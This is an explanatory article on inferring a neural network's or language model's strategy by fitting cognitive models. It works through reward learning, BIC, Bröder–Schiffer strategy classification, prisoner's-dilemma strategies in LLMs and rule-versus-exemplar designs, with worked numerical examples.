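# Inferring a neural network's strategy from its behavior with fitted cognitive models

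## What does it mean to infer a network's strategy from its behavior?

A neural network learns from examples, and nobody writes down the procedure it ends up following. The network's *strategy* is that procedure described as steps or a formula rather than as neurons and weights. A standard way for psychologists to work out how people decide is to write several candidate procedures as mathematical models, adjust each model to fit a person's choices, and see which one predicts the choices best. Researchers now apply the same method to neural networks, especially large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

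Accuracy alone does not reveal a network's strategy, because different strategies can produce the same answers. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small Transformers (the network design behind current language models) to label strings of brackets true or false. Two procedures solve the training task perfectly. A network can count, and answer "true" if the string has as many opening as closing brackets. Or it can check nesting, and answer "true" only if the totals match and closing brackets never outnumber opening ones at any point from left to right. Each of the million training strings passed both tests or failed both. All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the same kind.

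The string ))(( separates the two procedures. It has two brackets of each kind, so a network that counts brackets will answer "true", while one that checks nesting will answer "false". On 1,000 strings of this sort, Li and colleagues found one cluster of networks that counted, another that followed the nesting rule, and a small third cluster whose answers depended only on the first bracket. The networks in the third cluster must have used that shortcut only on unfamiliar strings, because it mislabels half of the false familiar ones. Knowing a network's procedure would therefore let someone predict its answer to ))((, which its accuracy figures alone would not.

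Language models trained on real text differ in the same way. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, to decide whether one sentence follows from another. On the usual test the copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On sentences with subject and object swapped ("the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor") they scored from 0% to 66.2%. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes the copies that failed as using something like a bag of words, which records which words occur but not their order.

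Cognitive scientists routinely infer hidden processes from observable behavior, and machine-learning researchers have begun to organize around this work. The first workshop on the subject, CogInterp, took place in San Diego on December 7, 2025, at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. The *CogInterp* session abstract places "cognitive interpretability" between tests of what a network can do and the study of its internal parts. The spotlight talks listed in CogInterp's *Accepted Papers* include one by Sonia Krishna Murthy and colleagues on using cognitive models to interpret how language models trade off values.

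### Fitting a cognitive model

A cognitive model is an explicit formula or program that takes what a subject has seen so far and gives a probability for each possible response. For example, a rule-based model decides by checking whether a few features meet a condition, and an exemplar model decides by how similar a new case is to stored examples. A model of learning from reward is the easiest kind to work through by hand, and *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019) uses one as its running example.

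A learner chooses repeatedly between two slot machines, A and B, and each choice pays 1 or 0. The model keeps an estimated value Q for each machine and updates the value of the chosen one after each payment r:

Q(new) = Q(old) + α × (r − Q(old))

The term in brackets is the *prediction error*, the gap between the payment and the expectation. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of that gap the learner takes on board. A second formula, the *softmax* rule, turns values into choice probabilities:

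P(A) = exp(β·Q_A) / (exp(β·Q_A) + exp(β·Q_B))

The sensitivity β sets how strictly choices follow values. At β = 0 the learner picks at random, and at very large β it nearly always picks the machine with the higher value.

Suppose both values start at 0.5, the learning rate is 0.2, and the learner picks A and receives 1. The prediction error is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so A's value rises by 0.2 × 0.5 to 0.6. With β = 5, the probability of choosing A next is about 0.62. If the learner chooses A again and receives 0, the prediction error is −0.6, A's value falls to 0.48, and the probability of choosing B on the third trial is about 0.52.

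The *likelihood* of a set of choices is the probability that the model assigns to the whole set. For the sequence A, A, B it is 0.5 × 0.622 × 0.525, or about 0.163. A model that presses buttons at random assigns the same sequence a probability of 0.125, so the learning model fits slightly better. Fitting means searching for the values of α and β that maximize the likelihood. In practice researchers maximize its logarithm, because the product of hundreds of probabilities becomes too small for a computer to store accurately. They also repeat the search from several starting points, because a search can stop at values that are better than nearby ones but not the best overall.

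A model can fit the data closely without capturing the learner's strategy, especially when there are few trials. The likelihood of the choices A, A, B is highest when α = 1 and β is very large. With these values, the learner considers only the most recent outcome for each option and nearly always chooses the option it values more. The model then predicts the second and third choices almost perfectly, but three choices are too few to show that the learner works this way. Wilson and Collins give the extreme example of a model with one parameter for each choice, set to the choice itself, which fits the data perfectly but cannot predict new choices.

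Testing on held-out data is the most direct protection: fit the model to some of the choices and see how well it predicts the rest. That is awkward where each choice depends on the ones before it, as in learning tasks. A common substitute is the *Bayesian information criterion*, or BIC, which charges a model for its flexibility:

BIC = k·ln(n) − 2·ln(L)

Here k is the number of free parameters, n the number of choices and L the highest likelihood the model can reach. The preferred model has the lowest score. With 200 choices, each extra parameter adds a penalty of about 5.3 points, so it has to raise the log-likelihood by more than 2.65 to lower the score overall.

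Both methods only rank the candidate models that the researcher included, and Wilson and Collins note that there are infinitely many others. The top-ranked model may still describe the data badly, so careful studies also check absolute fit (whether the model agrees with the data within chance error) and model recovery (whether the comparison picks the right model when the data come from a known one).

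### What counts as a response, and who is the participant?

A person in an experiment responds by pressing a button, while a language model responds by producing text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each token, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. An experimenter can therefore read the probabilities of "A" and "B" directly, or ask the same question many times in fresh conversations and count the answers.

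Reading the probabilities takes less computation and gives a graded measure from a single run. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, did this with five language models, using the probabilities of the first token of each answer. They acknowledge that treating such a probability as the model's preference is an assumption. They also had to turn off reasoning, the text that many current models write before they answer. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) points out that a model may already have settled on an answer in its reasoning text, in which case the probabilities at the answer measure only the last step. Some commercial models do not return probabilities. For several older Claude models, *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) instead samples repeatedly and treats the frequencies of the answers as probabilities.

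Sampled answers also depend on the *temperature*, a setting that rescales the token probabilities before the draw. Higher values spread the choices more evenly across tokens, while lower values favor the most likely one. For a one-token answer to a fixed prompt, doubling the temperature halves the log-odds between two options. A softmax rule fitted to the sampled answers will then have half the sensitivity β, even though the network has not changed. Fitted sensitivities from two studies are therefore hard to compare unless both report the temperature.

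Asking a model for its probabilities is a poor shortcut. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) reports that the choice probabilities a language model states differ from those its actual choices imply. In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) compared probabilities read directly from language models with the models' answers to questions about language. According to *Production and Perception in LLMs* (2026), they found that the two diverge, and that the gap grows as the question moves further from next-word prediction.

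It is less clear what should count as a participant. When researchers train many small networks, each network can count as one. Li and colleagues varied the random seed for the starting weights and the order of the training data, and got networks with different strategies. A commercial language model has one set of weights, and a new seed changes only which tokens are sampled. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, ran each model 30 times per condition and fitted their formulas to each run as if it were a person. When a run rated many wins and losses in one prompt, the 30 fitted curves shared a few slopes. When each run saw its own earlier ratings, the slopes varied more. Thirty runs are probably closer to one person tested thirty times than to thirty people, and how much they vary depends on the prompt format.

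The prompt matters more than the seed, and averaging over prompts can create a strategy that no prompt produces. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) had six language models play a two-player game in which the best policy, in its symmetric version, is to choose each action half the time. Foster used 12 versions of every prompt, swapping the letters that named the actions and the order in which they appeared. In one role, with reasoning on, Google's open model Gemma 4 chose whichever action was listed first in all 1,440 replies. Because the order varied across versions, the pooled data showed it choosing each action exactly 50% of the time, as a perfectly random player would. A softmax model fitted to those data would put β at zero, which means random choice, even though the order of the list predicts every reply.

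Wasson and colleagues found the same problem in moral choices. They asked five models which of two wrongs was worse, for many pairs of wrongs, and tested whether any ranking could account for the answers. Averaged over six levels of severity and two orders of presentation, the answers of four models fitted a ranking. But that ranking matched none of the individual sets of answers behind the average, and reversing the order of the options changed the result in 26 of 30 comparisons. It is sensible to fit each prompt version separately or to give the cognitive model a parameter for the order bias. Wilson and Collins show with simulated learners that adding a parameter for a preference between left and right makes the estimates of α and β much more accurate, even when the preference itself is not of interest.

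### Evidence from inside the network

A fitted model also yields *latent variables*, unobserved quantities that the model computes on each trial, such as the value 0.6 and the prediction error 0.5 in the example above. If the network works as the model describes, something like these variables should appear in its activations, the numbers its units pass along as it processes an input. Researchers who have the network's weights can record and change any of its activations.

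A *probe* is a small model, often a linear one, that learns to read a quantity from a network's activations. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) had people and language models sample four buttons, one of which showed red 90% of the time and the others 50%, and then name the odd one. They fitted a model to the choices to estimate what each player believed about the buttons in each round. In the open model gpt-oss-20b, the recorded activations followed the trajectory that the fitted model predicted.

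A *sparse autoencoder* doesn't require such a hypothesis in advance. It is a second network that learns to reconstruct the activations from a large dictionary of features, using only a few at a time. Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to something a person can name. Li and colleagues note that the dictionary depends heavily on the data used to build it.

Probes and sparse autoencoders show what information is present in a network, but the network may not use that information. Researchers test for use with an *intervention*, in which they change or remove some internal activity and see whether the output changes. Li and colleagues had found parts of their bracket networks that tracked violations of nesting, and networks with such parts usually followed the nesting rule. When they disabled the tracking, some networks got worse at following the rule, but networks with the most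 common type of tracking got better, which suggests that this type had hindered the strategy even though it was a good sign of it.

### Three claims of rising strength

"The network uses strategy X" can mean several things, and the evidence needed differs a great deal.

The weakest claim is that the cognitive model predicts the network's responses to cases like those already tested. Accurate predictions on held-out data support this claim, but a change of format alone can make it fail. Marks and Vollberg asked language models to rate how winning or losing different amounts would feel. For the two models they tested in every format, the ratings followed a steeply curved function of the amount when each outcome had its own prompt, and a nearly straight line when all the outcomes were in one prompt. Each formula predicts the ratings well in the format it was fitted to and badly in the other.

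A functional claim is stronger, because it means that the formula gives the same answers as the network across a whole range of inputs, including ones nobody has tried. More test cases of the familiar kind add little support for it. Testing it requires *diagnostic items*, cases like ))(( on which the competing models predict different responses. Even these support the claim only for the kinds of input they cover, as the networks that switched to the first-bracket shortcut show.

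A mechanistic claim is about the computation inside the network. Nesting, for example, can be checked by keeping a running count and confirming that it never drops below zero, or by repeatedly deleting adjacent pairs until no more can be deleted. The two procedures give the same answer for every string, so if the network makes no errors, no diagnostic item can tell them apart. Proofs show that behavior can leave such questions open in other settings too. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, point out that two systems can produce similar outputs by different internal computations, and they treat a close behavioral fit as the start of a mechanistic investigation. Guiomar and colleagues likewise write that their fitted model's explanations "remain behavioral", and use them as hypotheses about what to look for in the activations.

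A claim about a network's strategy is more specific than a functional claim but less specific than a mechanistic one. It specifies the steps the network follows, which matching answers alone do not establish, but not which neurons carry them out. Behavior can rule out a strategy fairly easily. For example, one well-chosen set of strings is enough to show that a network does not simply count. Showing that a network does follow particular steps usually requires finding errors that only those steps would produce, or examining the network's internals.

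## How does strategy classification work?

Suppose people have to judge which of two cities is larger from four clues: whether each city has an international airport, is a state capital, has a university, and has a major-league football team. They might go by the single best clue, add up all the clues, or guess. In 2003, Bröder and Schiffer published a method for inferring which strategy a person uses from their choices alone. *Generalized outcome-based strategy classification* (Hilbig and Moshagen, 2014) explains the method with a small example and then fixes a weakness in it.

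In the example each clue, or *cue*, is either present (1) or absent (0). A cue's *validity* is how often it points to the right option, counting only the pairs in which the two options differ on it. The four cues have validities of .90, .80, .70 and .60, and the experiment uses three kinds of pair, or item types:

| Cue (validity) | Type 1: A | Type 1: B | Type 2: A | Type 2: B | Type 3: A | Type 3: B |
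|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue 1 (.90) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cue 2 (.80) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cue 3 (.70) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cue 4 (.60) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

*Take-the-best* checks the cues from most to least valid and picks the option favored by the first cue on which the options differ. Cue 1 favors A in every item type, so take-the-best always picks A.

*Equal weights* counts the cues each option has and picks the option with more. It picks A on type 1 (three against two), picks B on type 2 (two against one) and guesses on type 3 (three each).

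*Weighted additive* also adds up the cues but gives the more valid ones more weight. A cue with a validity of .50 is no better than a coin toss, so Hilbig and Moshagen subtract .50 from each validity, which leaves weights of .40, .30, .20 and .10. A wins by .90 to .40 on type 1 and by .90 to .60 on type 3, but B wins by .50 to .40 on type 2. The last strategy, *guessing*, picks at random.

### Why counting agreements misleads

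Counting how many of a person's choices agree with each strategy can be misleading, because choices can agree with a strategy the person never used. Someone who follows weighted additive perfectly for 100 trials of each item type chooses A 100, 0 and 100 times on types 1, 2 and 3. These choices agree with take-the-best on 200 of 300 trials, or 67%, because the two strategies predict the same choice on types 1 and 3. Agreement with equal weights can't be counted on type 3 at all, because equal weights makes no prediction there.

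Bröder and Schiffer look at which item types the disagreements occur on. People who follow a strategy still slip, because they get tired or press the wrong key, but there is no obvious reason for them to slip more on one item type than on another. The method therefore gives each strategy a single error rate e for all the item types on which it predicts a choice, and fixes the rate at .50 where it predicts a guess. To fit someone who uses weighted additive perfectly, take-the-best would need error rates of 0, 1 and 0 on the three item types, and no single rate comes close to that. If each item type had its own error rate, take-the-best could fit any data.

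### A winner that fails the test

Suppose a person chooses between A and B 100 times on each of the three item types, and picks A 80, 70 and 60 times. Take-the-best predicts A every time, so the other 20, 30 and 40 choices count as errors. The error rate that makes the data most probable is the overall share of errors, 90/300 = .30. With that rate, the strategy predicts 70 choices of A on every item type.

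The statistic G² measures how far the observed counts O are from the expected counts E:

G² = 2 × Σ O × ln(O/E)

The sum runs over both responses on all three item types. For take-the-best, type 1 contributes 2 × [80 × ln(80/70) + 20 × ln(20/30)], or about 5.1. Type 2 matches exactly, so it contributes nothing. Type 3 contributes about 4.5, which brings the total to 9.7.

Weighted additive does much worse. It predicts B on type 2, where the person chose A 70 times, so its errors on the three item types are 20, 70 and 40, for an error rate of 130/300 = .43. The types contribute 24.2, 29.0 and 0.5 to its G². For equal weights, only the first two types count toward the error rate, which is 90/200 = .45, and the G² contributions are 27.5, 25.5 and 4.0. Guessing implies 50 expected choices of A on each type, which gives contributions of 38.5, 16.5 and 4.0.

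| Strategy | Predictions | Error rate | G² | 5% limit | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | A, A, A | .30 | 9.7 | 5.99 | 15.4 |
| Weighted additive | A, B, A | .43 | 53.7 | 5.99 | 59.4 |
| Equal weights | A, B, guess | .45 | 57.0 | 5.99 | 62.7 |
| Guessing | guess, guess, guess | .50 (fixed) | 59.0 | 7.81 | 59.0 |

The BIC column adds a penalty of ln(300) = 5.7 per free parameter to G², which ranks the models in the same order as the earlier formula. Take-the-best has the lowest BIC by more than 43 points, so a researcher who reported only the ranking would classify this person as a clear take-the-best user.

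The limits in the table test absolute fit. The data contain three free counts, one per item type, and estimating take-the-best's error rate uses one, which leaves 2 degrees of freedom. If the person used take-the-best with a constant error rate, G² would exceed 5.99 in only 5% of experiments and reach 9.7 in fewer than 1%. The method therefore rejects take-the-best, even though it won the comparison, and leaves the person unclassified. BIC alone would not have revealed the poor fit. A model with a separate error rate for each item type fits perfectly, but the penalty for its three parameters brings its BIC to 17.1, which is still worse than take-the-best's.

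However, the test's result depends on the amount of data. With the same proportions but 30 trials per item type, G² would be 2.9 and take-the-best would pass. A good absolute fit in a short experiment may just mean that there were too few trials to detect a misfit.

Researchers usually add a ceiling on the error rate, commonly .30 or .40, so that they don't select a strategy whose predictions are barely better than chance. The error rates for weighted additive and equal weights exceed both ceilings here.

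### Recovery, and errors that vary

In model recovery tests, Bröder and Schiffer's method does very well when the simulated choosers make errors at a constant rate, as it assumes. With a 10% error rate, it correctly identifies the weighted additive strategy in 99% of data sets.

Hilbig and Moshagen then changed only the choice rule. Their simulated choosers still added up weighted cues, but chose A with probability 1/(1 + exp(−4δ)), the softmax rule with a sensitivity of 4, where δ is A's lead over B in the weighted sums. For item types 1, 2 and 3, the leads are .50, −.10 and .30, so the probabilities of choosing A are .88, .40 and .77. These choosers therefore depart from weighted additive's predictions on 12%, 40% and 23% of trials, respectively. In 1,000 simulated data sets with 30 choices per item type, the method classified fewer than 30% as weighted additive. It left 67% unclassified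 and assigned the remaining 3.5% to equal weights or take-the-best.

That is a serious failure, because people do choose more consistently when the difference between options is larger. The repair is to require only that the errors come in the right order. Whatever the exact curve, someone who responds to the size of the lead should err least on type 1 and most on type 2, so the model becomes

e₁ ≤ e₃ ≤ e₂ ≤ .50

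To fit a model with this constraint, Hilbig and Moshagen write e₃ as a fraction of e₂, and e₁ as a fraction of e₃. If a person chooses A 80, 40 and 70 times out of 100 on item types 1, 2 and 3, then e₂ is .40, e₃ is three-quarters of that (.30), and e₁ is two-thirds of e₃ (.20). Weighted additive with this constraint still can't fit the 80, 70, 60 choices from the take-the-best example, because it predicts that B is chosen on at least half the type 2 trials. A version of take-the-best that errs more often the further down the cue list it has to look can't fit them either, because cue 1 decides all three item types and the error rate would therefore be the same for each.

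The repaired model needs a different penalty for flexibility. BIC penalizes it as much as a model with no constraints because both have three parameters, even though the constraints allow only 1/48 of the possible combinations of error rates. Hilbig and Moshagen instead use *minimum description length*, which sums the highest likelihood the model can give to each data set the experiment could have produced. A model that can fit almost anything has a large sum and therefore gets a heavy penalty. With this criterion and the order constraints, the method recovered the right strategy in 97.4% of data sets overall and in 99.2% of those generated by the probabilistic version of the weighted additive strategy.

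Strategies missing from the candidate list are harder to deal with. Hilbig and Moshagen simulated choosers who counted cues but ignored the first one, and who therefore guessed on type 1 and chose B on the other two. The method classified 93% of them as using equal weights and the rest as guessing. When Hilbig and Moshagen added a baseline model with three unconstrained error rates, the method selected it in 99.9% of these cases, correctly leaving the choosers unclassified. It still recovered the listed strategies almost as well as before.

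The repair also changes the results for real people. Hilbig and Moshagen gave 79 participants 32 trials of each item type. The original method left more than a third of them unclassified, while the new one left three unclassified and assigned 87% of the participants to one of the two versions of weighted additive. Which version people use is less certain, because the result can depend on the selection criterion. In a poster, Heck (2017) reported on 104 people with 40 trials per item type. One criterion put 46% of them in the deterministic version and 32% in the probabilistic one, and another reversed the two figures. Under both criteria, about 78% added up weighted cues.

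### More measures, better items and mixtures

Even with perfect recovery, choices cannot always separate the strategies, because weighted additive can produce the same choices as the others. With weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, each weight exceeds the sum of the smaller ones, so the weighted sum always picks the same option as take-the-best. With four equal weights, weighted additive is identical to the equal weights strategy. Glöckner (2009), in *Investigating intuitive and deliberate processes statistically*, concludes that the shares of people classified as using the two simpler strategies are upper limits.

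Glöckner's remedy is to record decision times and confidence as well. Take-the-best should take longer when the best cue doesn't distinguish the options, so the person has to look at another, whereas weighted additive involves the same number of steps for every pair. The method multiplies the likelihoods of the choices, times and confidence ratings. In simulations with a 25% error rate, correct classification rose from 79% to 94% for equal weights and from 61% to 83% for guessing. The extra measures help only if the strategies differ enough on them. When the differences in time and confidence were small, the method tended to favor whichever strategy predicted no difference.

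An easier improvement is to choose better items. *Diagnostic Task Selection for Strategy Classification in Judgment and Decision Making* (Jekel, Fiedler and Glöckner, 2011) presents a procedure that scores every pair of options by the average distance between the strategies' predictions and picks the highest-scoring pairs. In a simulation with five strategies and six selected pairs, each repeated ten times, classification from choices alone correctly identified the strategies of 76.1% of the simulated choosers. The figure was 41.6% with pairs drawn at random and 18.4% with low-scoring pairs. Adding decision times and confidence shrank the gap between selected and random pairs to less than four percentage points.

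Jekel and colleagues also describe what can go wrong without such selection. The *priority heuristic*, a simple rule for choosing between gambles, did well in its original test against prospect theory, an established model of risky choice, but the two made the same prediction in 89% of the problems. The heuristic did much worse in later tests with more problems on which their predictions differed.

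A person might also switch between strategies, going by price on some days and by quality on others. *A shift in strategy or “error”?* (Davis-Stober and Brown, 2011) compares single strategies with slips against *mixtures*, in which the person never slips but picks a strategy at random on each trial. Mixtures can be tested too. In the example above, anyone who mixes the four strategies without slips must choose A on type 3 at least as often as the average of types 1 and 2. The person who chose A 80, 70 and 60 times would have had to choose it at least 75 times on type 3, so a pure mixture fails as well. Davis-Stober and Brown also reanalyzed a classic experiment in which some people seemed to prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a. Only two of the eight participants fitted a strategy with such circular preferences, and mixtures of ordinary strategies fitted the other six best.

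It can be hard to tell a mixture of strategies from a single flexible one. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026) describes cue-based choice experiments on 250 people that ended with two accounts. One is a mixture of take-the-best and a form of weighted additive. The other is a single weighted sum in which the weights are the cue validities raised to a power that varies by person. A power near 0 gives equal weights, a power of 1 gives weighted additive, and a large power gives take-the-best.

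### What changes for a language model

If a language model answers the same prompt the same way every time, 100 repetitions provide no more information than one, but G² and BIC would still count them as 100 trials. For example, if a model repeatedly answers A, A, A to one prompt from each of three item types, take-the-best may fit without errors. But a coin would also produce A, A, A one time in eight, and a habit of always answering A would produce it every time. A better design uses many versions of each item type, with different objects and wording, and counts each version as one trial. Glöckner made a similar adjustment for people. Because their repeated answers to the same item type resemble each other, the simulations worked better when BIC counted item types instead of individual trials.

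Researchers can also easily collect many answers from a model, which creates the opposite problem when those answers do vary. With 1,000 calls per item type, the 80, 70, 60 pattern would give a G² of about 97. Almost any simple strategy will fail a test of absolute fit at that sample size, so the size of the misfit is more informative than whether the strategy passes.

Errors that depend on the order of the options are harder to detect, because data containing them can still pass the test. Suppose a model uses take-the-best on 60% of trials and picks whichever option comes first on the other 40%. If A comes first on half the trials of each type, the model chooses A 80 times out of 100 on all three types. These counts exactly match take-the-best with a constant error rate of .20, so G² is zero. Splitting the data by order shows that the model chooses A on all 50 trials of each type with A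 first, but on only 30 of the 50 with B first. Testing one constant error rate across the six groups gives a G² of about 98, well above the limit of 11.07. An experimenter should therefore treat each order as a separate item type.

Real models show biases of this kind. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) asked language models to compare pairs of entities on numerical attributes, and separately extracted the models' own figures for each entity. For the smallest models, a regression that used three surface cues and could also pick up the position of the options predicted the choices better than the models' own figures did. For larger models, the figures predicted more of the choices, though the regression remained competitive.

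The methods above also assume that trials are independent. If a model answers all the items in one conversation, it can read its earlier answers and repeat or balance them. Running each item in a fresh conversation prevents this.

The extra measures that help classify people's strategies are only partly available for language models. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) recorded the probabilities of answers A and B for most of its models, but only the choice for GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. These probabilities could stand in for confidence in Glöckner's method, but someone would first have to work out which probabilities each strategy predicts. Decision time has no obvious counterpart when the answer is a single token.

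Some work on cue-based choice in language models doesn't use likelihoods. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) compared a fitted model of choice with two simple rules, one that adds up the differences between options with equal weights and one that counts the attributes favoring each option. It scored all three by how often they agreed with the language model's choices on held-out cases. Even with held-out cases, this score mixes diagnostic cases with undiagnostic ones. Both simple rules also predict A in a tie, where Bröder and Schiffer would predict a guess, so a language model that leans toward A will appear to follow the rules more closely.

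### Strategies in repeated games

Researchers have gone further in classifying how language models play the repeated *prisoner's dilemma*. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. The strategy *tit-for-tat* starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. *Grim trigger* cooperates until the other player defects and then defects in every later round.

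Economists often use *strategy frequency estimation*, which Dal Bó and Fréchette introduced in 2011. It resembles Bröder and Schiffer's method, with a list of strategies and a constant error rate ε, but it estimates what share φ of a population uses each strategy instead of classifying every player separately:

L = Πᵢ Σₖ φₖ × (1 − ε)^aᵢₖ × ε^dᵢₖ

Here aᵢₖ is the number of player i's moves that agree with strategy k's prediction given the game so far, and dᵢₖ is the number that disagree. Because each prediction depends on the game's history, the formula allows for moves that respond to earlier ones.

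*Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) applied strategy classification to an experiment with 234 people, most of whom played against GPT-5.2. Each person played seven games. After each round there was an 80% chance of another, so games lasted five rounds on average. People cooperated in 49% of rounds when the players couldn't chat, 84% when they chatted before each game, and 85% when they chatted before each round. GPT-5.2 cooperated in the first round of at least 90% of games and rarely defected first. Tit-for-tat described its play best in all three conditions, and grim trigger accounted for a sizable share only when the players chatted before each game.

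Frequent cooperation makes these labels less certain. If neither player ever defects, tit-for-tat, grim trigger and unconditional cooperation all predict the same moves. Their likelihoods are then equal, so how to divide the shares among them cannot be determined from the data. Anwar and Georgalos warn that their estimates for human players identify strategies consistent with the play but do not cleanly separate the alternatives. Distinguishing tit-for-tat from grim trigger in GPT-5.2's play requires a partner who defects and then returns to cooperation, which is rare when cooperation seldom breaks down. *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) avoided the problem by playing language models against opponents that cooperated at random with a set probability, so many games included defections.

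The list of strategies can also be incomplete. Anwar and Georgalos describe work by Kasberger and colleagues in which simple reward-learning programs sustained cooperation partly through a cycling strategy that people hardly ever use. A list based on human play would have missed it. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) trained classifiers on simulated games played with four standard strategies, some with 5% random moves, and kept only labels with a predicted probability above 0.9. This threshold discards games that fit several strategies equally well, but it gives less protection against a strategy outside the list, because the probabilities are relative to the four listed strategies only and the method has no equivalent of Hilbig and Moshagen's baseline model.

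Researchers can also ask a language model for its decision in every possible situation, which is impractical with people. In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) told five models what had happened in the previous round and asked for the next move. They used the neutral labels L and R for cooperation and defection, and asked each model 50 times about the opening round and 50 times about each of the four possible outcomes of a round. The table compares four models' answers with the strategies they most resemble, using C for cooperate and D for defect. *Win-stay, lose-shift* repeats a move that scored well and changes one that scored badly, and *forgiver* defects only after the other player has exploited it.

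| Strategy, or model's cooperative answers out of 50 | Both cooperated | Only the other defected | Only this player defected | Both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | C | D | C | D |
| Grim trigger | C | D | D | D |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | C | D | D | C |
| Forgiver | C | D | C | C |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 0 | 1 | 21 |
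| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 | 13 | 49 | 28 |

Claude Sonnet 4 matched forgiver exactly, and GPT-4o matched grim trigger. Gemini resembled win-stay, lose-shift, but cooperated only 21 times out of 50 after both players defected. Pal and colleagues describe Llama's answers as a generous form of tit-for-tat. GPT-5 fell between win-stay, lose-shift and forgiver, cooperating 27 times out of 50 after it had exploited the other player. For the other four models, all 50 answers were the same in 11 of the 16 combinations of model and situation, so most of the evidence comes from varying the situation and very little from repeating it.

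Asking a model what it would do after every possible outcome covers situations that never arise in play, but it assumes that the model's choice depends only on the last round. When Pal and colleagues described the last two rounds in the prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 defected after mutual cooperation if the other player had exploited it in the round before. Its earlier label, "forgiver", did not reflect this because the first prompt described only the last round.

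The strategies also depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. The original prompt described a game lasting several rounds. When a new version gave the game a 1% chance of ending after each round, which still means a long game, Llama switched from generous tit-for-tat to grim trigger. Adding the sentence "Maximize your own number of points" led Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro to defect almost always.

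## How can an experiment separate a rule from similarity to stored examples?

Anyone could follow take-the-best or tit-for-tat from a few lines of instructions, without having seen any earlier cases. Another way to decide is to compare the new case with remembered ones. A birdwatcher may call a bird a finch because it looks like finches she has seen, without being able to say which feature she relied on. Psychologists have argued for decades about how much of human categorization works this way, and researchers who study neural networks have borrowed models and experimental designs from this work.

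### The Generalized Context Model

The standard model of categorizing by remembered cases is the Generalized Context Model, or GCM, which the psychologist Robert Nosofsky developed in the 1980s. It treats every item as a point in a space whose dimensions are features, such as size or hue. The model first computes the distance between the new item i and each stored example j:

d_ij = [Σₘ wₘ × |x_im − x_jm|^r]^(1/r)

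x_im is item i's value on feature m. The attention weights wₘ add up to 1, and a feature with a weight of 0 has no effect on the distance. With r = 1, the distance is the sum of the weighted differences, which suits features that people can easily attend to separately, such as shape and color. With r = 2, the formula gives straight-line distance.

Similarity falls off exponentially with distance:

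s_ij = exp(−c × d_ij)

An identical example has a similarity of 1, and the sensitivity c sets how quickly similarity drops as items move apart. Finally, the model adds up the new item's similarity to all the stored examples in each category and compares the totals. The probability of putting item i in category J is

P(J | i) = (Σ_{j in J} s_ij)^γ / Σ_K (Σ_{k in K} s_ik)^γ

With γ = 1, each category's probability is its share of the total similarity. A larger γ makes the model pick the category with the larger total more consistently, much as a larger β does in the softmax rule. The free parameters are c, γ and the attention weights.

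Psychologists usually derive the positions of the items from people's similarity judgments, though *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space* (2025) took them from a neural network and used the GCM to predict how people sorted 120 rocks into ten categories. Choosing positions is harder when a network is the subject, because nobody knows in advance which features it uses. Using simple items with two obvious features avoids most of this difficulty.

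A one-feature rule doesn't require positions or memory of examples. An example is "answer 'dax' if the object is green and 'fep' if it is purple", perhaps with a small error rate to account for slips.

### Three ways to train, one item to test

*Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths, 2022) used these two invented categories to compare the two kinds of learner. Color determines the category, and shape is a distractor. Each learner trains in one of three conditions and then has to categorize a green circle, which none of the conditions includes. The table shows how a color rule and a GCM that gives both features equal attention classify it, with one copy of each training item.

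| Condition | "Dax" examples | "Fep" examples | GCM: P("dax") | Color rule: P("dax") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | Green diamond | Purple circle | .50 | 1, but a shape rule fits equally well |
| Zero shot | Green diamond | Purple diamond | .80 | 1 |
| Partial exposure | Green diamond | Purple diamond, purple circle | .44 | 1 |

The GCM's numbers are for r = 1, γ = 1 and a sensitivity of 2.77, so one mismatching feature gives a similarity of exp(−2.77 × 0.5) = 0.25. Two mismatches give 0.25² = 0.0625.

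In cue conflict, the green circle shares its color with the only dax and its shape with the only fep. Both similarities are 0.25, so the model is split evenly between the two labels. A rule learner has no better basis for deciding, because "green things are daxes" and "diamonds are daxes" both explain the training items. This condition therefore reveals which feature a learner prefers. People generally favor shape, so Dasgupta and colleagues expect them to answer "fep".

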